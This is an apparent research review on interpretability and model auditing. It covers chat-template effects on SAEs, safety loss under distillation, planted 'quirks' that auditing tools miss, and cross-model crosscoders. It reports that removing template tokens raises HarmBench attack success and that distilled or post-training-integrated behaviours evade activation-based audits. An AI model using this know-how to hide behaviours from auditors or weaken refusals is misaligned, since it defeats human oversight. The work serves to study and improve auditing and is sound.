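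Template tokens also affect how well an SAE works. In *Training Superior Sparse Autoencoders for Instruct Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on tuned models in three ways. The first two used the usual method of joining texts together and cutting them into equal blocks, first with web text and then with conversations. The third was their own method, which processes each conversation separately in the model's chat template.

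The abstract gives errors of 0.65 for the new method and 5.20 and 1.51 for the others on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These are base-2 logarithms, and they cover only the special tokens. Converting them, and adding the figures for all tokens, gives a different picture:

| SAE training text | Error on special tokens | Error on all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Web text in blocks | 36.7 | 4.0 |
| Conversations in blocks | 2.8 | 2.8 |
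| Separate conversations | 1.6 | 2.6 |

The new method's error on special tokens is 23 times smaller than that of the SAE trained on web text. Across all tokens, its error is 35% smaller than that of the web-text SAE, but only 6% smaller than that of the SAE trained on blocks of conversation. Most of the overall improvement came simply from training on conversations.

The SAE's training text also affected how readable its features seemed. For one size of SAE on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GPT-4o gave one of the top two ratings to 27 of 128 features with the new method, compared with 9 for web text and 13 for blocks of conversation. The language model was the same each time, so the differences came from the SAEs. The test used conversations, which favours SAEs trained on them. Using web-text SAEs to compare a base model with its tuned version could make the tuned model's features look less readable.

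Li and colleagues found that a single feature often dominates at a special token. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one feature had an average peak of 248 at the marker that opens a turn, while the next strongest reached 2.9. One marker could therefore have a large influence on any score that averages feature strengths over a whole conversation. Moderately strengthening features tied to special tokens seemed to improve answers to a few questions, but strengthening them too much led to repetition and changes of language. Li and colleagues call these steering results preliminary.

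### Removing parts of the template

The template can also change how safe a model appears. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled small instruction-tuned students from larger teachers on harmless instructions, with or without the chat template. They then sent the students harmful requests, removing different parts of the template. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, before and after distillation with the template.

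| Format during the test | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full template | 12.2 → 39.8 | 11.6 → 19.6 | 17.7 → 30.8 |
| No markers for start of text or end of turn | 16.4 → 25.8 | 15.7 → 23.4 | 32.4 → 38.4 |
| No role labels | 22.3 → 24.8 | 17.8 → 26.0 | 48.8 → 45.8 |
| Request alone | 35.7 → 39.8 | 14.5 → 17.0 | 32.1 → 32.8 |

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that no single part of the template explains the loss of safety in all three families. In Llama, the loss after distillation is 28 points with the full template but 4 points without it, mainly because the original model is much less safe without its template. The distilled model is as unsafe with the full template as without it, which suggests that distillation removed the protection the template had given. The original Gemma depends much less on its template than the original Llama does.

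Testing only in the template also makes distillation without it look safer than it may be. Budathoki and colleagues tested Gemma students in both the template and a plain format. In the template, 19.6% of HarmBench attacks succeeded on the student distilled with the template and 14.3% on the student distilled without it. In the plain format, the order reversed, with 27.6% succeeding on the student distilled with the template and 34.8% on the other. The order did not reverse on SORRY-Bench, where the student distilled with the template was less safe in both formats.

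The same limitation applies to their analysis of activations. Gemma's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original after distillation without the chat template, and 0.53 after distillation with it. They measured both similarities only in the chat template, and the student distilled without the template had received no further training in that format. Its refusal direction on plain text may have changed more.

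### Teaching the base model the template

A third model would help separate the effect of learning the template from the other effects of tuning. Researchers could train the base model a little more on ordinary web text placed inside the template, until the template no longer harmed its predictions. This model would have learned the special tokens but would not have been trained to follow requests.

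In the invented example, the tuned model leads the base model by 0.20 in the template. If the new model scored 0.80 there, compared with the base model's 0.70, about half of that lead would come from the base model's unfamiliarity with the template. If it scored 0.90, the whole lead would come from that unfamiliarity. The researchers would also need a control with the same amount of extra training on plain text, in case the additional data alone made a difference.

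Researchers should test how easily the concept can be read from each model at two positions, the last word of the request and the last token before the reply. If the tuned model led at the last word in every format, tuning would have made the concept easier to read in general. If the tuned model led only at the template tokens, it would have learned to store the information there. An auditor would then need to keep the template when examining that model, even though this makes the comparison with its base model less fair.

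## How training method and distillation affect the comparison at equal behaviour

A base model and its tuned version behave differently, so interpretability tools unsurprisingly give different readings for them. It is harder to tell whether two models that behave alike can still differ in how readable their internals are. If they can, a model's internals may look clean because of how its developers trained it rather than how it behaves.

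In *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026), Szablewski and colleagues used several training methods to plant the same odd behaviours, or "quirks", in small models. They adjusted the training until the models showed each quirk about equally often, then checked how well interpretability tools could find it. *AuditBench* had already shown that the training method matters, but it had not matched the models on how strongly they showed the behaviours.

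### Seven ways to plant a quirk

Each quirk has a trigger, such as a question about food, and a reaction, such as recommending an Italian dish. The quirk expression rate is the share of responses to 435 trigger prompts that show the reaction, as judged by another language model. The table gives the rates for models built from OLMo 2 1B.

| Quirk | Before training | Quirk built into post-training | Other methods |
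|---|---|---|---|
| States one of eight false facts about baking cakes | 3.2% | 30.6% | 23.4–30.6% |
| Favours Italian food when discussing food | 3.0% | 11.5% | 9.2–14.5% |
| Mentions submarines when discussing the military | 20.7% | 80.5% | 74.9–77.5% |

The most realistic method, "integrated" training, makes the quirk part of the model's original post-training. OLMo's developers published all their training data, including about 378,000 preference pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two replies. Szablewski and colleagues repeated this stage after rewriting or adding pairs that showed the quirk. These pairs always made up less than 2.5% of the total.

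The other six methods add the quirk by fine-tuning the finished model on preference pairs, example conversations or documents that describe the behaviour. Each of these three kinds of data is used in two ways, alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data.

The researchers trained 42 models by using all seven methods for each quirk on both OLMo and Gemma 3 1B. They trained another 14 to test the effect of the order of the training data and five to test the effect of how they generated it, for a total of 61. Google has not released Gemma's post-training data, so the researchers ran OLMo's DPO stage on top of the finished Gemma model, which makes "integrated" training less realistic for Gemma than for OLMo.

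### How closely the models match

Every model was meant to score within six percentage points of the integrated model with the same quirk. The two OLMo cake models trained on documents scored slightly too low, at 24.4% and 23.4%, compared with 30.6% for the integrated model.

Six points is a loose standard for a rare behaviour. The Italian-food models' rates range from 6.2 to 11.5 points above the untrained model's, so one model has gained nearly twice as much of the quirk as another. Sampling error could explain some of that gap. The judge was also less reliable on this quirk, agreeing with the reference labels 89% of the time, compared with 99% for the other two quirks.

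The researchers ran two more checks for differences that the expression rate would miss. The first measured leakage, meaning how often the reaction appears when nothing has triggered it. On 1,000 general prompts, the reaction appeared in 0.14% of responses on average and in at most 1.0% for any directly trained model in the main results. In the second, a language model that did not know the quirk read ordinary samples of each model's writing and guessed what was unusual. It usually failed, but it did fairly well on the OLMo submarine models trained on documents. The researchers left those models out of the main results, along with their Gemma counterparts and any students distilled from either.

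Even so, Szablewski and colleagues say in a post about an earlier version of the work that they suspect the models still behave differently in ways that a single rate does not capture.

### Four tools and a failed fifth

The main tool was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers gave it activations from 20 prompts unrelated to the quirk and asked it to describe what the activations contained. A second language model guessed the quirk from these descriptions, and judges who knew the quirk marked the guess. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that marked the guess correct, at whichever of two layers gave the higher share.

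The other three tools were steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. All four used the difference between a model's activations and those of a common ancestor from before the DPO stage. Every difference therefore included the effects of ordinary post-training as well as the quirk, so the integrated models were compared with the rest on the same basis.

The researchers measured the noise floor, the score a tool gets when there is nothing to find, by having the judge for one quirk grade readings of models that had a different quirk. The oracle's noise floor was at most 6.4% at the middle layer and zero at the later one.

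They also tried an SAE on 12 Gemma models. On unrelated prompts, only one model exceeded the noise floor, and only slightly. On prompts about military subjects, all five submarine models exceeded it. An SAE could therefore help an auditor mainly when they already suspect the right subject.

### Different methods, different readings

The training method strongly affected how readable the quirks were. For the logit lens, the researchers added up the probabilities of all quirk-related words among the top 100 tokens. The table gives this total for the OLMo models, at the best of three layers.

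| Training method | Cakes | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 0.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| Preference pairs only | 0.07% | 0.9% | 20.8% |
| Conversations, mixed | 0.01% | 0.1% | 16.2% |
| Conversations only | 0.04% | 0.1% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.1% | left out |
| Documents only | 2.4% | 0.04% | left out |

Among the submarine models, the highest score is 20 times the lowest, though all five mention submarines at nearly the same rate. The training method that gives the highest score also changes with the quirk: training on documents for cakes, integrated training for Italian food, and training on conversations for submarines. Many of the smallest figures are below the noise floor, so their order means little.

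The choice of layer can also reverse which model appears easier to read. At OLMo's last layer, the submarine model trained only on conversations scores 68.7% and the one trained only on preference pairs scores 20.8%. One layer earlier, they score 0.3% and 10.1%, respectively.

Changing the base model also sometimes changed the ranking. With the oracle and steering, the training methods ranked similarly in OLMo and Gemma for Italian food, but quite differently for cakes. Having a reference model affected the results even more. Without one, the oracle scored all the Italian-food models about the same. The large differences between training methods appeared only when the oracle could compare each model with its ancestor.

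The most consistent result is that integrated models had the lowest or second-lowest score for nearly every quirk and base model, both with the oracle and with steering. The 2.4% in the Italian-food column may not be a real exception. It comes from the middle layer, and Szablewski and colleagues report elsewhere that only submarine models cleared the noise floor at that layer.

The source of the training data also affected how easy the quirk was to find. The original submarine models were trained on existing conversations that a language model had edited, and the quirk was generally harder to find in versions trained on entirely synthetic conversations. Among the models fine-tuned on preference pairs, the new versions mentioned submarines in 80.5% and 80.7% of responses, slightly more often than the originals at 77.5% and 74.9%. Weaker behaviour therefore does not explain the difference,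 at least for these models.

By contrast, when the researchers trained each OLMo cake model with three different data orders, the scores usually stayed close together. This suggests that the differences between methods are not just luck. However, this test was fairly easy to pass, because most cake models were hard to read and their scores had little room to vary.

### Why mixing in unrelated data did not hide the quirk

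*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reported that mixing in even one unrelated document for every ten on the subject made the traces of fine-tuning much weaker. Szablewski and colleagues mixed the two in equal amounts and found no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons with the oracle, mixing clearly lowered accuracy in two, clearly raised it in two and left it about the same in four.

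Matching on behaviour may explain part of the disagreement. In the earlier study, mixing may have hidden some quirks partly because the models had learned them less well, as was true of at least one model. In the newer study, the researchers could make up for this by training a mixed model for longer. The OLMo cake model trained on mixed preference pairs saw about 6,750 quirk examples, while its unmixed counterpart showed the quirk at a similar rate after about 2,690. But the mixed model saw more quirk examples in only three of the seven other comparisons between OLMo models fine-tuned on pairs or conversations.

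Another difference between the two studies is that the earlier one read activations from the first few tokens of web text, while Szablewski and colleagues used chat data. They also discovered late that about 36% of their main source of unrelated conversations was duplicated, which may have made the mixed data less varied than they intended.

### Students that hide what their teachers show

The researchers then used their models as teachers. Each teacher answered a set of prompts, and they trained a fresh model of the other architecture, OLMo or Gemma, on the answers. They stopped training when the student showed the quirk about as often as its teacher. This produced 96 students, of which they report 87 after exclusions.

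| Models | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated models only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers fine-tuned on preference pairs | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated teachers | 4.8% |

Students scored lower than directly trained models for every quirk and both architectures, by 5 to 55 percentage points. The last two groups scored about as low as the noise floor at the middle layer, so their quirks were almost undetectable with this tool. Steering and the two lenses gave similar results, but the researchers ran them on only some of the students.

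Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models are easy to interpret partly because their fine-tuning data is written in an unnatural style, which leaves a mark on the activations. A distilled student learns from its teacher's ordinary replies, so it would pick up the quirk without that mark.

This can only be part of the explanation. All the students were trained on a teacher's written replies, yet those taught by conversation-trained models were about five times as readable as those taught by preference-trained ones. The difference probably came through the text of the replies. Fine-tuning on unnatural conversations may have made the teachers write unnaturally, and training on their replies may then have left some of the same mark on the students. If so, the teachers' behaviour differed in a way that the quirk expression rate did not capture, as the researchers had suspected.

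The explanation fits another group of students less well. Their teachers had no quirk training and showed the quirk only because of an instruction in the prompt, which the students never saw. These students were among the easiest to read, but that may be because some showed the quirk without a trigger in up to 3.2% of responses and some were easy to identify from their writing alone.

### Subliminal learning

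The researchers gave teachers and students different base models to avoid subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to it. In the standard example, a teacher with a preference for cats generates sequences of numbers, and a student trained only on those numbers develops the same preference. This seems to depend on the two models having the same starting point. If it had happened here, a student could have acquired its quirk from hidden patterns in the replies as well as from their content.

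The precaution may have been unnecessary. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that subliminal learning disappears when all of a student's weights are trained, as they were in this experiment. The paper finds it only with LoRA, which uses less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The strength of the effect depends on the size of that addition. Other researchers still treat subliminal learning as a real risk. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), for instance, studies how much of the hidden signal for one trait is shared with similar traits.

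Using different base models also leaves open whether students are hard to read when they share a base model with their teacher. One small piece of evidence suggests they may not be. The models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* include a 7-billion-parameter Qwen that acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Its activations on unrelated web text pointed to "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and an AI agent given these readings described the preference well enough to earn the top grade. This is a single model with very narrow training, so it is weak evidence about ordinary distillation.

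### What happens to circuits in a smaller student

The students in *The Model Organism Lottery* were about as large as their teachers. Developers more often use distillation to make a smaller model, which can do the same task in a different way from its teacher.

In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with its six-layer student, DistilGPT-2. The student had learned to match GPT-2's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the text alone. Both models had to continue a series of numbers, such as 1, 2, 3, scattered through a text. Haskins and Adams measured how much higher each model scored the correct next number than the last number given. They then disabled attention heads and other components one at a time, and kept those whose removal reduced this margin by at least 20%.

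DistilGPT-2's circuit was much smaller than GPT-2's. It lacked one head that GPT-2 used to detect repeated items, and it seemed to combine the work of two of GPT-2's later components in one. It also depended more on each remaining head. The table gives the drop in margin first as a share of each model's normal margin (6.12 for GPT-2 and 3.75 for DistilGPT-2) and then in absolute terms.

| Disabled head | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 | GPT-2, absolute | DistilGPT-2, absolute |
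|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers | 33% | 88% | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Moves them to the last position | 42% | 73% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Finds the next number | 35% | 78% | 2.1 | 2.9 |

Haskins and Adams conclude that the student is more fragile. The percentages overstate this somewhat, because the student starts with a smaller margin, but its absolute loss is still between 7% and 62% larger than its teacher's. The student also lost more on average in two other pairs, BERT with DistilBERT and Llama-3.1-8B with a 4-billion-parameter student.

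The student is therefore "cleaner" in one sense, since it does the task with fewer components. But the quirks in the other study's students were harder to find. Distillation can therefore make a model look better on circuit size and also make an audit of it more likely to fail, although no one has yet measured both in the same models.

Haskins and Adams also propose a score for how closely a student's computation follows its teacher's:

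A = (1/|M|) Σ S · (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

They pair each teacher component with the most similar student component. S is the similarity of a pair, I_T and I_S are the teacher and student components' influence on the task, each relative to the most influential component in its own model, and |M| is the number of pairs.

The score can stay high even when a student fails. On a task where the model has to work out who receives an object, GPT-2 succeeds and DistilGPT-2 does not, yet the score is 0.92. One likely reason is that the score weights all 156 of GPT-2's components equally. If only ten matter for a task, the other 146 have almost no influence in either model, so their influence matches automatically. If their activations were also similar, the score would reach 0.94 even if the ten that matter matched nothing in the student.

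### One circuit that survived and one that did not

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, examined that failure more closely. Given "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a bottle to", a model should answer "Mary". GPT-2 was right 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 35.2%, which is worse than picking one of the two names at random. They suggest that DistilGPT-2 may favour the name that appears twice. No head in DistilGPT-2 copied the correct name as some GPT-2 heads do.

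DistilGPT-2 did much better on a second task, which was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. It succeeded 87.3% of the time, compared with 94.0% for GPT-2. A head in DistilGPT-2's layer 4 had almost the same attention pattern as the layer 9 head that GPT-2 uses for the comparison, with an average correlation of 0.945.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as the student moving the circuit to an earlier layer, and propose that circuits survive when they fit within the student's depth. A simpler possibility is that the head never moved, because DistilGPT-2 began as a copy of every other layer of GPT-2. In both models it is head 1 of its layer. The three pairs of heads in Haskins and Adams's table also have matching numbers (4, 11 and 1). With 12 heads per layer, all three pairs would match by chance only once in 1,728 cases. The name-copying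 circuit may have failed because some of the layers it needs were not copied.

This limits what DistilGPT-2 can show about distillation in general, because a student that starts from unrelated weights has no copied heads to keep. Neither study compares DistilGPT-2 with a six-layer model trained without a teacher, so the effects of distillation can't be separated from the effects of having fewer layers.

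The study also shows that a poor choice of layers can make a student look unreadable. An SAE trained on GPT-2 had 35 times the reconstruction error on the student when the researchers matched layers by number, comparing layer 5 of each model. The average correlation between a feature's activity in the two models was only 0.09. The correlation rose to 0.53 when they matched the models' last layers instead.

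### Training a student to keep the mechanism

If ordinary distillation does not preserve a mechanism, developers could try to preserve it deliberately. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, start from a circuit that earlier research has already found in the teacher. They pair each student head with a teacher head that has a similar effect on accuracy when disabled, then train the student with the loss

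L = L_task + λ Σ (1 − CKA)

The first term rewards correct answers. The sum over the paired heads rewards similarity between the student's and teacher's representations of the inputs, as measured by CKA.

In one task, the model had to remember which object was in which box. A 3-billion-parameter Llama student rose from 72% to 82% accuracy, compared with 78% for ordinary distillation and 85% for the 8-billion-parameter teacher. Pairing the heads at random lowered accuracy to 63%, so the choice of pairs mattered. On questions about what characters in a story believe, the gain over ordinary distillation was only two points, from 63% to 65%.

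Wadhwa and colleagues also checked whether the mechanism itself had transferred, using a 1-billion-parameter student and new prompts.

| Measure | Before training | Trained on answers only | Circuit distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA between paired heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention to the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Correlation of the heads' importance with the teacher's | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

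The rise in CKA is unsurprising, since the student was trained to increase it. The other two rows are better evidence because the student was not trained directly on either measure. They suggest that the student's heads partially take on the roles of the corresponding heads in the teacher.

The method requires the teacher's weights, a circuit that researchers already understand, and a student with some ability at the task. A developer might use it to keep a mechanism that a safety monitor relies on. It would not help with a hidden behaviour, because nobody would know which circuit to preserve.

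### What a quiet reading is worth

A tool may find a behaviour easily in one model and not in another only because the first had narrower training. The oracle's accuracy was 41.1% across all directly trained models but 10.8% for those with the quirk built into post-training. Building the quirk into post-training is closer to how an unwanted behaviour would arise in practice.

The other inference is that a model is probably safe if a tool finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden quirk, and that the oracle never raises a false alarm. If the chance of detection is 41.1%, one reading that finds nothing lowers the probability to

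0.10 × 0.589 / (0.10 × 0.589 + 0.90) = 6.1%

If the tool finds nothing in a typical student, where it has a 16.3% chance of detecting a quirk, the probability that the student has the quirk falls only to 8.5%. For a student of an integrated model it falls to 9.6%, so the auditor has learned almost nothing from the reading. Repeating the reading would help less than one might expect, since a tool that misses a quirk once is likely to miss it again in the same model.

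These detection rates come from models with about a billion parameters and harmless quirks. Deception in a much larger model could be easier to find because it may involve richer and more distinct concepts, or harder to find because the model has more ways to represent it.

### What would settle whether this holds at scale

Researchers could repeat the experiment using quirks that matter for safety on larger OLMo models, whose training data is also public. The original experiment needed little compute. An integrated run took about four hours on four high-end GPUs, and a separate fine-tune took about half an hour on one GPU.

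A larger version should train each quirk to several expression rates, such as 10%, 30% and 60%. In the existing models, quirks that were expressed more often tended to be easier to find, but each rate belongs to a different quirk, so the effect of the rate cannot be separated from the effect of the quirk itself. Researchers should also match the models more closely, for example by checking that a classifier cannot tell which training method produced a given reply.

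Two more groups of models would help explain why students are hard to read. The first, students with the same base model as their teachers, would separate the effect of distillation from the effect of changing the base. The second would be directly trained models whose fine-tuning data had first been rewritten in the base model's own style. If these were as hard to read as the students, the unnatural style of the original data would be the main reason that directly trained models are easier to read, and benchmark makers could correct for it without distillation.

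If integrated models and students remained hard to interpret at 30 billion parameters, with closely matched behaviour, success on ordinary model organisms would be a poor guide to auditing released models. If the gap instead closed as models grew, the low scores would mostly reflect how little today's tools can extract from very small models.

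## Whether model diffing can compare unrelated models

The tools in *The Model Organism Lottery* all relied on an ancestor model, but an auditor often doesn't have one for a new model from another developer. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken try to compare unrelated models directly. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) sets aside part of its dictionary for each model. It has found a few real differences in behaviour, but it also labels thousands of other features as exclusive to one model, mostly for no clear reason.

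### How the dedicated crosscoder works

Standard crosscoders favour shared features because these help reconstruct both models' activations, and they almost never make a feature fully exclusive to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B and selected the 500 features most specific to each model. On average, the Llama features still had 11% of their total decoder length in Qwen, and the Qwen features had 17% in Llama.

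The DFC decides before training which features may be exclusive. It divides them into a group for model A, a group for model B and a shared group, with strengths f_A, f_B and f_S. The loss is

L = ‖a_A − â_A(f_A, f_S)‖² + ‖a_B − â_B(f_B, f_S)‖² + α L_aux

Here a_A and a_B are the two models' activations, and each reconstruction uses only that model's own group of features and the shared group. A feature in A's group has no direction in model B, so errors in reconstructing B's activations cannot push it towards being shared. The last term, with α = 0.03, revives features that have been inactive for 10 million tokens by training them on the remaining error.

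In the main experiments, the dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5% (about 6,550) reserved for each model and the other 90% shared. It was trained on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web pages and half from chats, with tokens matched by their text. The DFC explained the same share of variance as a standard crosscoder (0.817), and its features were as easy to describe (a detection score of 87.8% for both). We therefore cannot tell from these standard scores which crosscoder is better at finding differences.

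### A test with known answers

To test the DFC, Jiralerspong and Bricken built artificial activations from 2,048 known concepts, each a random direction in 256 dimensions. Each of two artificial models had 51 exclusive concepts, and they shared the rest. The second model's directions were a random linear transformation of the first's. The DFC recovered more exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with reserved shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts, as is probably true for real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shortest in the DFC.

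The DFC also usually gave more false positives. Some of the features it labelled exclusive matched shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

Some false positives are unavoidable if the reserved groups are too large. With 2,048 features and 5% reserved for each model, each model would have 102 reserved features for 51 exclusive concepts, so at least half of them would have to be duplicates, inactive features or mistakes. Nobody knows how many exclusive concepts real models have. Sharing is also probably simpler in the artificial models than in real ones, since every shared concept has one direction in each model and is equally active in both.

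### Carrying a direction from one model to another

If the shared features really correspond, they should be able to translate a steering direction. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction v_A that makes Llama sycophantic (excessively flattering and agreeable) and found the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it. They then averaged the same features' Qwen directions:

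v_B = Σ w_i d_i^B / Σ w_i

where w_i is the cosine similarity between v_A and feature i's Llama direction. After they rescaled v_B to the length of the original, it made Qwen flatter users in much the same way. No single feature was close to the original direction (the highest similarity was 0.38), so the translation did not just copy one "sycophancy" feature. Directions for "evil" and for making up facts also transferred.

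The evidence is sample replies for three directions, with no measure of how often the transfer works. It also supports only the shared part of the dictionary, and the DFC could match shared concepts well but still put many others in the wrong group.

Jiralerspong and Bricken use a separate check for the exclusive features, called the exclusivity score. They train a linear map (with a constant shift) from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. They send a feature's direction through the map, steer each model with its own version, and have Claude Opus 4.1 rate from 1 to 5 how similar the effects are. The score is 6 minus that rating, so 5 means the effect did not transfer. Among features with a clear steering effect, the DFC's exclusive ones were concentrated at 5, while many of the standard crosscoder's scored 1.

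A score of 5 can also mean that the map failed. One feature made Llama talk about floating islands, but its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Presumably Qwen can represent floating islands and the translated direction just disrupted its output. A random sample of features with the top score includes ones for hiking trails, winter weather and Ubuntu installation. A fairer test would compare these scores with those of shared features, which ought to transfer. A shared feature that scores 5 suggests an error in the map, the judge or the label marking it as shared.

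*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that linear maps miss much of what two models share. The paper fitted linear maps between four small base models from different families. On average, a map explained 61% of the variance in the other model's activations, while translation through a shared dictionary of sparse features explained 73%. However, the dictionary method used the true length of the activation being reconstructed. In an earlier set-up, removing this information lowered its score by about 6 points, equal to half of the 12-point gap. A feature that a linear map cannot translate may therefore still have a counterpart in the other model.

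The quality of a map may also depend on how closely the models are related. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) measured how well directions linked to behaviour line up across models. The average correlation was 0.75 between base models and their instruction-tuned versions, 0.63 within a family and 0.48 across families. For randomly chosen coordinates, it was 0.22 over all pairs. Two distantly related models could therefore appear to have more exclusive features than two closely related ones only because the map between them is worse.

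### The differences it found

Jiralerspong and Bricken made two comparisons: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. These are the main features they found.

| Model | Feature | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Adding it produces propaganda; subtracting it reduces censorship |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Adding it makes the model praise the United States |
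| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | Adding it causes needless refusals; subtracting it stops refusals |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ChatGPT identity | Adding it makes the model call itself ChatGPT |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Much the same as in Qwen3-8B |

Qwen also had narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese loans to developing countries. Every feature in the table had an exclusivity score of 5.

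The steering evidence is strongest for the Party feature. Qwen normally refuses to discuss 4 June 1989, but with the feature subtracted it described the protests and the military response. Across 30 prompts about China, its answers changed steadily with the steering strength and stayed coherent. The American feature also worked at modest strength. When asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement, Llama normally lists Singapore, Norway and three other countries. With the feature at half its highest natural strength, Llama ranked the United States first in one category after another.

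Other results are weaker. Llama answered a request to describe India by praising the United States, but only when the relevant feature was set to ten times its highest natural strength. GPT-OSS reliably called itself ChatGPT only after its writing had begun to break down. It stopped refusing to write out song lyrics when the copyright feature was subtracted, but it mostly invented them, so the feature controls the refusal and not access to the text.

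Jiralerspong and Bricken describe the DeepSeek result as a replication in a separate model. But that model is built on Qwen3-8B, as its name indicates, so the same feature could have come from the shared ancestor. Finding it again shows that the method can recover a feature against a different comparison model, but it is not an independent example of a Chinese model with this feature.

The search was also partly guided. The crosscoder's training used no labels, but a language model then picked out features related to a list of possible harms that included censorship. Jiralerspong and Bricken already expected political features from earlier research. The copyright feature is better evidence that the method can find something unexpected, although an auditor could also have noticed the refusals by asking both models for song lyrics.

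### Why the number of exclusive features means little

Jiralerspong and Bricken state that most of the features labelled exclusive do not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. The table shows how few remained at each stage.

| Exclusive features | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 5,929 | 5,178 | 6,505 | 6,532 |
| Active and easy to describe | 5,129 | 4,133 | 5,376 | 5,455 |
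| Flagged as possibly important | 251 | 351 | 185 | 276 |
| Presented as behavioural differences | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only eight of the 1,063 flagged features became main findings. Many of the rest had near-duplicates among the other model's flagged features. Qwen and Llama each had "exclusive" features for hacking, violence, sexual content, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules, yet both models refused such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms. A simpler explanation is that each of the DFC's reserved places can be used for only one model, so once the true differences run out, training can still lower the loss by filling the remaining places with copies of shared concepts.

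The first row therefore mostly reflects the choice of 5%. With 1%, no model could have had more than about 1,310 exclusive features. The counts cannot show which model is cleaner or even how different two models are.

The percentage of active features that are easy to describe, 87% for Qwen and 80% for Llama, is still poor evidence that Qwen is cleaner. The figures come from one crosscoder and cover only the features that ended up in the reserved groups, and there is no untrained version of either model for comparison.

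Jiralerspong and Bricken also use "exclusive" in a limited sense. They claim that Qwen has a direction for Party alignment with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. Llama may well understand the concept but represent it differently. An auditor therefore cannot conclude from a missing direction that a model lacks the corresponding behaviour.

### Different seeds and group sizes

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested how stable the findings are by training DFCs with smaller exclusive groups and repeating the 5% version with two more random seeds.

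| Feature | Standard crosscoder | DFC, 1% | DFC, 3% | DFC, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party alignment (Qwen) | Found | Found | Found | 3 of 3 seeds |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | – | Found | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending (Qwen) | – | – | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong (Qwen) | – | – | – | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan (Qwen) | – | – | – | 2 of 3 |
| Five others | – | – | – | 1 of 3 each |

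Only the Party alignment feature appeared every time. The standard crosscoder found it too, but ranked it 1,898th among the features leaning towards Qwen, where an auditor could easily have missed it.

The seed could also change an auditor's view of the two models. The second 5% run found several features about China in Qwen but none of the listed political features in Llama. An auditor with only that run might have concluded that Qwen had a political slant and Llama did not. Training several DFCs and keeping only the features that recur would reduce this problem, though each run takes about a day on one high-end GPU.

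### Two runs of the same model

The obvious null test is to train the same model twice from different random starts and compare the results. The tokenizer, architecture and data would be identical, so nearly everything the DFC labelled exclusive would be due to chance or to the tool. Jiralerspong and Bricken report no such test; they changed the crosscoder's seed but not the model's. Their most similar experiment is preliminary work on base and fine-tuned models, where they encountered "mirror features", a problem known from earlier crosscoders, and had trouble isolating exclusive features.

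Relative decoder norms would not help here, because a DFC's reserved features have relative norms of 0 or 1 by design, even if the two models are identical. With a standard crosscoder, these norms could show that it found no differences between two identical copies of a model.

As a related control, Ognev and colleagues trained two SAEs with different seeds on the same Qwen model and matched each feature to its most correlated feature in the other SAE. The median correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.45 between SAEs trained on different models. About two-fifths of the shortfall from a perfect correlation therefore appeared even when the model was the same. They tested only one pair of seeds.

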